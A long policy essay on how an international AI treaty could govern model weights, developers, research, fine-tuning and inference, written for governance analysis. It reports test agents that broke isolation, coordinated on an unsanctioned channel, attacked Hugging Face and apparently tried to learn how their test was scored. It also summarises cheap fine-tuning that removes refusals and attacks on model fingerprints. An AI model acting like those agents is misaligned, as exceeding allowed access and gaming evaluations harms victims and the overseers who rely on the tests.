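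Developers can plant a fingerprint in a model, such as a secret question to which only that model gives a particular answer. Fingerprints often survive ordinary fine-tuning, but Anshul Nasery and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that defeated ten recent schemes while leaving the models useful. A government hiding a stolen model could probably do the same.

Distillation is harder to trace because the student model doesn't reuse the teacher's weights. Watermarks, faint statistical patterns in a model's text, may help. Tom Sander and others (2024) detected training on watermarked answers even when these made up only 5 percent of the training text. This works only if the teacher's developer added a watermark, and a careful developer could rewrite the answers before training a student on them.

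### The disputes over distillation

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid this when the aim is to build a competitor. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, which include AI-generated text. Both companies' accounts could be partly true, and outsiders can't settle the matter without DeepSeek's training data.

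Anthropic made a larger and more specific accusation in February 2026. It said DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The evidence came from Anthropic's own records, and the company competes with all three.

If the figures are right, distillation can require very little computation. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 500 tokens (word fragments) and came from a model with 100 billion weights, generating them would take about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Even ten times that amount would be a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a leading model. The student model also needs its own training, but a limit on training computation would not account for most of what it gained from the teacher.

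An export control on weights would not have stopped this either, because the people using the accounts needed only the model's answers. To limit distillation, companies would have to check customers' identities, watch for accounts that send questions in bulk and share reports of suspicious accounts with each other. These measures regulate access to a service, and they work only while the teacher model's weights remain private.

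### Should developers be free to publish weights?

The first argument for open weights is that they help research. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* explains that researchers can retrain an open model to see how new data changes it, or examine its internal parameters to learn how it produces answers. A closed service rarely allows either. Some of this research is about safety, so a ban on publishing weights would also restrict people trying to find and fix the risks. The Bureau of Industry and Security made a similar point in 2025 and added that small companies had built many of the leading translation tools on open models. Governments that do not want to depend on a foreign company's service have another reason to support publication.

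The case for controlling weights is that their publication cannot be undone. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, wrote in 2024 that developers who release weights can no longer withdraw access or see what people do with the model. The operator of a closed service can block an abusive customer or fix a dangerous fault for everyone at once, but anyone can keep using a faulty version of an open model.

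Competition with China has pushed American policy toward openness. Tech Brew suggests that the administration left open models out of its review partly to encourage American companies to publish more of them and compete with cheap, increasingly capable Chinese ones. A unilateral limit on open release would achieve little if a comparable Chinese model were free to download. But because neither country could restrict open release effectively alone, there is also an argument for including it in a treaty.

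A treaty should not exempt all open weights, because a developer could then escape its duties by publishing its model. Banning all open weights would sacrifice useful research to control many models that pose little danger. A narrower rule would require outside testing only before the publication of a model more capable than the best open one. The tests might miss a dangerous ability and would delay the developer, but they would take place before publication, when a refusal could still keep the weights from spreading.

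## Regulating developers through licenses and audits

A treaty that regulates weights has to settle when a modified model counts as a new one, but that question matters much less if the treaty regulates the developer. Under an entity-based rule, an organization takes on duties because of its size, its spending or the kind of work it does. Those duties cover all its work on AI, including models it sells, models it never releases, and matters that involve no particular model, such as how it screens new employees.

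### Why "the model" is an unstable unit

Ball (2025) observed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers change their models' weights almost weekly. Some updates add features and others only fix faults, so a law that attaches duties to each new model needs a way to tell them apart. Researchers are also working on continual learning, in which a model would keep adjusting its weights while people use it, leaving no finished version to license.

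Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) extended this argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Much of o1's strength at mathematics and coding came from the extra computation it used to answer each question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at the same tasks, yet it was almost certainly trained with too little computation for the bill to cover it.

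Some dangers come from what a developer does rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret method for training much better models, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such a theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable when tested separately, but someone could use them together to do serious harm.

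A law could instead apply once a model shows dangerous behavior, which is closer to what people fear. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such behavior. A company that caught its model deceiving testers would face new duties, while a competitor that tested less would stay exempt.

Some advocates of supervising AI developers compare them to banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself instead of approving each product as they do with drugs, which rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory. A supervised AI developer would report at fixed intervals on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in every AI system it was training, storing or running, and would report major decisions in between. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at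 the Frontier* (2026) proposes a version of this for the automation of AI research, with confidential quarterly reports to the US government and notice of material changes within four business days.

These arguments are convincing for reporting and security but less useful for a ban. A treaty that forbids certain training runs still has to define those runs, and the developer's size does not help with that. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties will concern particular models. Their claim is about which organizations a law should cover, and they take no position on how strict it should be.

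### Which organizations count

One sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. If it counted only the previous year's spending, a well-funded new company could train its first large model before the law applied to it.

California's SB 53 has two levels of duties. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer has heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue therefore has the heavier duties if its parent company has $600 million. An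 investor's revenue doesn't count if the investor has no control over the developer.

The legislature's June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computation for such models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced the spending threshold with a revenue threshold like California's. Illinois' SB 315 also uses a revenue threshold.

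| Rule | What it counts | Period | Related companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Over $1 billion spent on general-purpose AI research | Previous year, or plans for the current one | Not specified, but courts could combine companies that split up to evade the law |
| SB 53 (heavier duties) | Over $500 million in revenue, and a model above 10^26 operations | Previous year for revenue | Adds the revenue of affiliates |
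| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Over $100 million spent on computation for frontier models, and at least one such model | All years together | A buyer of all rights to a model takes over the duties |

Revenue is easy to audit, but a revenue test can miss a dangerous project that isn't earning money. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, reportedly raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product to sell. A spending test could cover such a company before it has customers.

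A small firm could stay below either kind of test and still train a dangerous model. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.1 million. A company could therefore do hundreds of runs a year at the level the MIRI draft bans without reaching a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be insufficient if models well behind the leading ones could help people make biological weapons. They say they have no very good answer to that problem, though they favor heavy investment in defenses. They doubt that strict limits on possessing such models would work without close international coordination, which a treaty is supposed to provide.

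A revenue test alone would also cover every large supermarket chain. California avoids this by adding a computation threshold, but that brings back part of the problem that entity-based rules were meant to solve. A spending test needs a definition of AI research, and companies could evade it by recording researchers' salaries under another heading.

State laboratories are even harder to regulate. A ministry's laboratory may have no revenue, and its budget may be secret. A spending test could formally cover it, but the state would then be regulating itself.

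### Licenses, auditors and the power to stop a model

The lightest entity-based rules only require disclosure. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe stricter rules that would require a developer to adopt a plan for managing risk, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire outside auditors for its riskiest decisions. The rules for nuclear power plants are at the strictest end, requiring an operating license for each site, constant inspection and security clearances for staff.

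The United States came close to licensing AI releases in June 2026, though it passed no licensing law. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable, a new Anthropic model. According to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, the order at first covered only non-Americans, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by withdrawing the model from everyone. Two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The government also pressed OpenAI to limit its next model.

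In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball complained about what he called a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials in charge. A license needs published conditions so that developers know what they have to comply with. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published technical thresholds for export controls, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its own assessment methods secret. Under a treaty, the rules could likewise be public and the tests secret.

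According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the Commerce Department license private auditors, called "independent verification organizations", to assess the largest developers, which the bill defines by their earnings. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes a bill with the same auditing arrangement. That bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other part of the government, including the president, could do so.

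That limit responds to a concern raised in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, which warns that a government with broad power to shut down models could use it to censor companies it dislikes. The paper argues that officials should have to defend any shutdown before a judge. It also favors a clear trigger, such as the one in a discussion draft from Anthropic, which defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This protects companies from arbitrary orders, but officials would still have to predict whether a model could cause that much harm.

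Auditors have their own conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them. The same problem affects a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA reduces the problem by giving public representatives a majority on its board, though critics worry that these representatives can develop conflicts of interest too.

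Ball still prefers several private verifiers to one regulator. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a single licensing body could not deal with the whole range of AI risks and would hold too much power. In his 2025 paper, developers would volunteer for private verification in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This might work for companies in countries where victims can sue, but a state laboratory would have almost no reason to join.

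### Certifying states

A treaty could require each state to license its developers, inspect them and punish violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes similar duties. Each party must ban people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing what the convention forbids states to do, extend its criminal law to violations by its citizens abroad, and set up a national authority.

But a state can pass a good law and then fail to enforce it. Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed a certification scheme in 2023 to solve this. States would write agreed minimum standards into national law, and an international organization would check whether each state's law and enforcement met them. The organization would not license companies itself. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also stop selling AI chips to that jurisdiction.

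Civil aviation already has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits the national agencies that supervise airlines. The United States also assesses these agencies against the same standards, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Because the airlines were penalized for their regulator's weakness, they had a reason to lobby for a better one.

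The trade penalty would be harder to apply to AI than to aviation, where an airport can turn away a plane. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with help from an uncertified model. Restricting chips or direct sales of AI services would be more practical.

Countries without leading developers could also use access to their markets to regulate foreign ones. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr under which countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, would admit AI companies only if they accept mandatory testing and independent audits. This would not need the consent of the United States or China, but it would put less pressure on companies with a large home market. According to Mint, Chinese developers could survive an American ban on their models because they have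 such a market.

Rasser suggests a less adversarial approach in which the United States would create a review agency by law, and allies would recognize one another's reviews. That would spare developers from repeating the same tests in several countries, but it assumes the governments already trust each other.

Certification would be weakest against the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers. Few countries could stop buying AI services from both, so a finding against either might have no consequences. The organization would also need evidence that didn't come from the national regulator. Its staff could review randomly chosen license files, watch inspections and interview employees. They could also compare a developer's declared work with the chip register to check whether the company was using far more hardware than its license application described.

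### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who arrives after a model is finished sees little of how the company made it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can watch decisions as people make them and see models it never releases.

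Ordinary testing by outsiders has limits. When the UK's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Developers can also ignore what outside evaluators find. Embedding evaluators inside a company would give them more time and access, but a voluntary promise to do so doesn't give them the power to stop anything, and the company can withdraw it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

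*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a law that would place independent examiners inside AI developers, as American regulators station staff at large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which keeps staff in its contractors' factories to oversee weapons production. Those staff work for the buyer, which can refuse a faulty product. An AI examiner would need a comparable power, such as referring a case to an agency that can suspend a license.

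The White House Accord on Super Intelligence places fewer demands on developers. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on September 29, 2026, but no Chinese company did. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It may help a later treaty mainly because the American signatories will already have an auditor and a responsible committee when a licensing law is passed.

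Under a treaty, the examiner's nationality would become a problem, because China would have little reason to trust an American examiner at OpenAI, and OpenAI would suspect a Chinese one of spying. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that examining an AI developer could easily produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done. One compromise would be a team from both countries that works on the developer's premises and may report only whether the company complied.

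### Limits on research and researchers

The MIRI draft goes further than licensing companies by restricting research. Article VIII covers research that advances toward superintelligence or endangers verification of the agreement, to keep more efficient training methods from undermining the draft's FLOP limits. Research on training a model across many small clusters is an obvious example of work that endangers verification. The agreement's technical body would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled, and states would have to monitor controlled research.

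Article IX sets out how to check compliance, mainly through national agencies, interviews with researchers and whistleblower protection. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted but say the list might eventually grow.

The restrictions are a serious threat to liberty, because a researcher could break the law by publishing an equation, and a government with the power to question scientists about their ideas could use it against critics. They could also limit safety research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it more capable. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but think the risk is smaller than on the current course.

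American courts faced a similar question in 1979, when the government obtained an order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The episode suggests that courts may allow limits on publication in extreme cases, but that such limits fail once one copy of the information gets out.

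Enforcement would be difficult even without a leak. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already clear in experiments of 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 could run in about half a minute. Data center inspections would not detect an experiment that small. But developers need far more computation to learn whether a new method still works at large scale, and inspectors could detect those tests. The research limits would therefore most plausibly slow open publication and large organized projects, but they would probably not stop a few determined people from developing a promising idea.

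### Relocation, spin-offs, contractors and military programs

A developer that dislikes its regulator can move to another country. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A treaty could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and hold citizens responsible for what they do abroad, but this would only work if the new host country handed over evidence or suspects. Regulating hardware provides a better check, because a company can send its weights and staff abroad in a day but would need to give notice and get permission to move 10,000 registered chips under a system like MIRI's.

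A company might instead divide its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. Courts can already treat related companies as one, for instance when a bank and its subsidiaries share an owner. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such evasion would be particularly obvious in AI because so few companies work at the frontier. They seem to be right as long as the parent company controls the subsidiaries.

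The right approach is less clear when researchers leave to start an independent company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes an imaginary Google DeepMind spin-out, Unicorn AI, that falls under a future federal law before its next training run. The run would use four times the law's compute threshold, and the company spent more than $100 million on training the year before. In California, the same company would become a frontier developer as soon as it began the run, but it could avoid the heavier duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

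Using contractors can also make it unclear who is responsible for a model, because one company might design it, another train it and a third operate it. A treaty could make the company that commissions the training responsible for the whole project, and require data centers to refuse large jobs from unlicensed customers. Contracts would have to give inspectors access to the contractors' records.

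The largest gap in licensing is military programs. A civilian licensing agency normally has no authority over a defense ministry, and a company that supplies both civilian and military customers could move its most sensitive work into a classified contract. Governments can also hide military work in civilian organizations. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons program in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

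Licenses would not have revealed Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program, because the government issuing the licenses would also have been running the program. A secret AI program would need thousands of chips as well as scientists, so foreign inspectors would have a better chance of finding it if the treaty also tracked hardware and gave them access to military data centers.

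## Fine-tuning, inference and deployment

Chip registers, inspections, compute thresholds and licenses mostly control how people make a model. A finished model can still become more dangerous when someone retrains it cheaply, gives it more computation for each task, or runs thousands of copies at once. Article I of the MIRI draft forbids states from deploying superintelligence, but Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, and the draft's FLOP limits apply only to training.

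Scher and colleagues deliberately left out numerical limits on inference because controls on inference would be more invasive. They also thought that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. That may not hold if an agreement begins later, when stronger models are already in use.

### Removing safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this cheaply. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than 20 cents to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples. On their test, the share of harmful answers rose from about 2 percent to nearly 90 percent. The same year, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. Afterward it refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests and kept its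 general abilities. Dmitrii Volkov (2024) removed the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in half an hour on one GPU.

Even if that GPU had been an H100 at full speed, it would have performed only about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in half an hour. The MIRI draft requires approval only above 10^22 FLOP, more than 5,000 times as much. Its limit of 10^23 FLOP on retraining older models is meant to stop only large modifications. A threshold low enough to cover Volkov's experiment would also cover an hour and a half of computing on a gaming card.

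Removing a refusal only exposes information already in the model. Adding new hazardous knowledge takes more computation, but still not much. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on such text. The models were resistant to up to 300 million tokens of this training. Less than a tenth as much had been enough to defeat safeguards that developers add after pre-training. By the usual formula, training on 300 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or three and a half hours on one H100. The models were small, and a test of knowledge does not show that anyone could make a weapon.

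Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. Fine-tuning therefore seems much better at removing a model's safeguards than at turning a weaker model into a leading one.

The remaining safeguards therefore depend on who runs the modified model. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can still filter the answers with a separate program or suspend the customer. Ansari points out that changing the weights removes restraint trained into the model but leaves these outside controls in place. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own chips also controls the surrounding software and can switch off every filter. A FLOP threshold cannot prevent this, so any test that a treaty requires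 before a developer publishes weights should include an attempt to remove the safeguards.

### More computation for each task

A model can also do more without any change to its weights. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which lets it correct mistakes. It can try a problem many times and submit the best attempt. Developers can build it into an agent, a program in which the model takes an action, such as running code, reads the result and chooses the next action.

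Repeated attempts help because a rare success becomes likely over many tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model finds a way into a server on 2 percent of attempts, it has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognize a successful one, which is easy for a break-in but hard for a political forecast.

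The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles, measured the effect of extra computation at inference in December 2024 with an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model scored 75.7 percent with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024, which used about 172 times the computation. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on a newer test with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. The gap is more informative for a regulator because it came from the software around the model, though the two scores do not show how much extra computation contributed.

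Parallel copies matter for a different reason, which is how much work they can do at once. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 10^13 FLOP per second to write 50 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. If an H100 runs at a tenth of its full speed, a plausible rate for inference, it can run about ten such copies. A data center with 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 28 hours at full speed, then run 100,000 copies of a 100-billion-weight model. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could run 160 copies.

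Critics argue that thresholds based on training miss these gains. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives the EU AI Act as an example. Its 10^25 FLOP threshold counts the computation "used for its training", and Caputo thinks this wording would have to be read quite broadly to include the computation a reasoning model uses to answer. The Act also refers to "models", while the danger may come from a whole system of models, tools and memory. Caputo adds that regulators have been able to focus on a few rich companies because pre-training is so expensive. If cheaper methods produced equally strong systems, regulators would have to watch many more developers.

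Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a model that needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach some ability in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it can reason longer or try repeatedly. If these figures were right, a model trained at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with a hundred times as much computation.

There are two good replies. First, models learn to reason at length during post-training, and the EU counts that computation. Second, Caputo was writing in early 2025, amid reports that pre-training was running out of useful data, but a few months later xAI released Grok 4 after the largest training run Epoch AI has estimated. A training threshold therefore still covers many of the strongest models. It is a less reliable guide to how capable a model will be with a large inference budget. This weakness is most serious for a ban, because a legal model could become more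 capable after inspectors have approved it.

The MIRI draft deals with this only indirectly, through its limits on research. The notes to Article VIII say that the prohibition must cover better algorithms for inference as well as training. However, the draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models leaves out techniques that do not change the weights, such as prompting. The technical body would have to decide whether a programmer who writes better agent software is doing restricted research.

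### Use before release

A developer can use a model internally long before releasing it to customers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure warrants some caution. The report still weakens the assumption that running existing models contributes little to building stronger ones.

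Two months earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

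The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents were the likely source, according to the company's incident report.

A license that applied only to public launches would not have covered these agents, because the attack came from a test. A limit on training runs would not have covered the test either. Inspectors who checked whether OpenAI's chips were doing inference would have found that they were, which the MIRI draft allows. The attack may not have needed much hardware. If the model used 100 billion weights for each token, which is a guess, 1,200 agents could run on about 120 H100s, which is far too few to detect by satellite and well below the scale that Baker and colleagues had in mind.

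Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. Ansari cites legal research finding that the EU AI Act applies to AI systems inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the duties mean for inference in practice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But most of the law's definition of such an incident involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count.

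### What a treaty could regulate instead

An agreement could cap inference. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) explains why limiting the computation in each run would not be enough. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference than about how it grows with training, and the relationship depends on the task and the model. Several people can run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other. An agent can save its results for another run, so it is unclear where one run ends. If an agent keeps learning while it works, training and inference are no longer separate.

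A cap on the total number of chips a company uses for inference would avoid the problem of defining a run, but it would be very blunt. A cap low enough to rule out 1,200 agents might allow only about 120 H100s, far fewer than a popular chatbot needs to answer ordinary questions.

Customer checks by cloud providers are more selective. Banks already have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI. This duty suits large training jobs, because few customers rent thousands of chips for months. Ansari notes that inference is harder to monitor this way, since requests are small, frequent and often come from other programs. The international system against money laundering, which covers more than 200 jurisdictions, shows that such checks can work on a large scale.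 But it took about thirty years to build, and it limits evasion only because governments coordinate.

Such checks would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running its own agents. They also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The treaty would have to decide which government checks the customer when, for example, a person in Kenya sends a request to an American company whose data center is in Ireland.

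A deployment license could cover OpenAI's tests if it applied from the first internal use rather than from the public launch. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. To limit the burden, a treaty could let developers test a new model on a small, isolated set of chips, and require a license before they connect it to the internet or let it run many agents. The July incident suggests that inspectors should also test the isolation rather than accept the developer's description.

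Incident reports would be the easiest duty to introduce, because they require no new technology and reveal little about a model's design. Ansari cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate AI incident reports from legal liability and have an independent body investigate, as many countries do after a plane crash. Companies hide less if a report does not automatically become evidence against them. The treaty would need to define incidents to include failed tests and break-ins that injure no one. The reporting deadline would need to run from when anyone finds the damage, because a developer may not yet know that its agents caused it.

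Osogami prefers to limit how long agents can act without human intervention. He argues that a few actions in a row are probably safe, but nobody can be sure that thousands or millions are safe when an agent chooses them to reach a goal. In the simplest version, regulators would raise the limit one action at a time, allowing 51 in a row, for example, once experience had shown that sequences of up to 50 carry very low risk.

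With a limit on the number of actions an agent takes, developers can record actions without having to predict everything the agent might affect. But many small increases in the limit can add up to a dangerous one, and developers can learn little about 5,000 actions from experience with 50. If each agent is limited to 50 actions, 1,200 agents that share their results can take 60,000 together without any of them breaking the limit. A rule on autonomy would therefore have to count the actions of communicating agents together. In July the agents used an unsanctioned channel, so a developer that relied on its own plan of which agents could communicate would have counted wrongly.

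### How ready the tools are

Ansari's taxonomy of September 2026, the most systematic assessment of these tools, rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the evidence is reliable, and seven restrict the system. Ansari based the ratings on research papers and on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, mostly as they stood in May 2026.

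| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Metering use, identifying account holders, filtering outputs, limiting request rates, suspending access |
| Near-term (about 2 to 3 years) | 2 | Proof from secure hardware that a particular model ran |
| Requires research (about 5 to 10 years) | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used for each request |

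Ansari assigned all the ratings, and a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Unweighted kappa was 0.53. Both numbers are imprecise because they are based on only seven mechanisms.

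"Deployable now" means only that a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. The label applies even to reports of capability tests, which depend on trusting the company that ran the tests. Ansari therefore also assessed how well each mechanism would work against different opponents. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the model itself, seventeen were inadequate and none was adequate.

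That last result is the most important one for a treaty. Most of these tools depend on the honesty of whoever operates the model, and a government that wanted to cheat could run the model on its own chips, without filters or usage records. Ansari gives partial credit to three mechanisms: proof from secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits. The credit for rate limits seems generous, because a state with its own data centers does not need a commercial provider's permission to send more requests. Ansari accepts that hardware controls and international agreements would have to make up for these weaknesses.

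Ansari also rated how useful each mechanism would be in different settings, including an international agreement. Ansari rated five as central to an agreement: tracking where requests are processed, keeping inference within agreed borders, proof from secure hardware, signatures on agents' actions, and shared reporting of capability tests. Filters, rate limits and suspensions were rated as only supporting, since national law would enforce them. Ansari rated rules on what agents may do and the isolated environments they run in as irrelevant to a treaty, because a treaty cannot configure each system. After the Hugging Face attack, that last rating looks too dismissive. States could agree on a minimum standard of isolation and leave national agencies to enforce it, as they already do with aircraft safety.

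### What the inference is for

Inspectors can check that chips are doing only inference much more easily than they can learn what the inference is for. They can distinguish training from inference by physical signs such as power use and network traffic, without reading anyone's data. No such sign shows the purpose of the inference. A model that looks for flaws in a bank's software does the same arithmetic whether the customer works for the bank or plans to steal from it. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to read the request and the answer, and they would often need to know who the customer was.

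Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to act before models become more capable. AI companies already scan requests for signs that a user wants to make a biological weapon, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough the scanning is or whether it would remain reliable with stronger models. An agent's written reasoning can provide another clue, but researchers have found that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Ansari rates it as adequate only against users with low or moderate resources.

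Scanning also produces many false alarms for each dangerous request it catches, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter catches 99 percent of those while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. It would flag 99 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones. Someone would then have to read about a million harmless conversations a day, including questions about illness, divorce and debt, or let another program judge them.

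Ansari compares this kind of monitoring to the surveillance of communications, and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow monitoring that is detailed enough. Companies' current practices already conflict with such monitoring. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring records for 30 days by default, but approved customers can have it keep none of their data. Hospitals, law firms and criminals might all insist on this arrangement.

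A treaty could reduce the intrusion by examining only large operations. If inspectors looked only at customers and developers who ran hundreds of agents for days, they would leave almost all private conversations alone, and this limit would still have allowed them to examine OpenAI's July test. The operator could run a jointly approved filter inside the data center and give inspectors only the totals, which would fit the MIRI draft's aim of keeping military secrets and user data from the technical body. The governments would still have to agree on what the filter looks for. A filter that finds requests for nerve-agent recipes could be changed to find criticism of the president too, and inspectors who saw only totals would not notice unless they could check the filter's code.

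## Chips and models that exist before the agreement

When an AI agreement takes effect, its parties will already own tens of millions of AI chips and many trained models. A rule that covers only new chips and new training runs would not apply to them. Some plans accept this because chip production is growing so fast that new chips should soon far outnumber the old ones.

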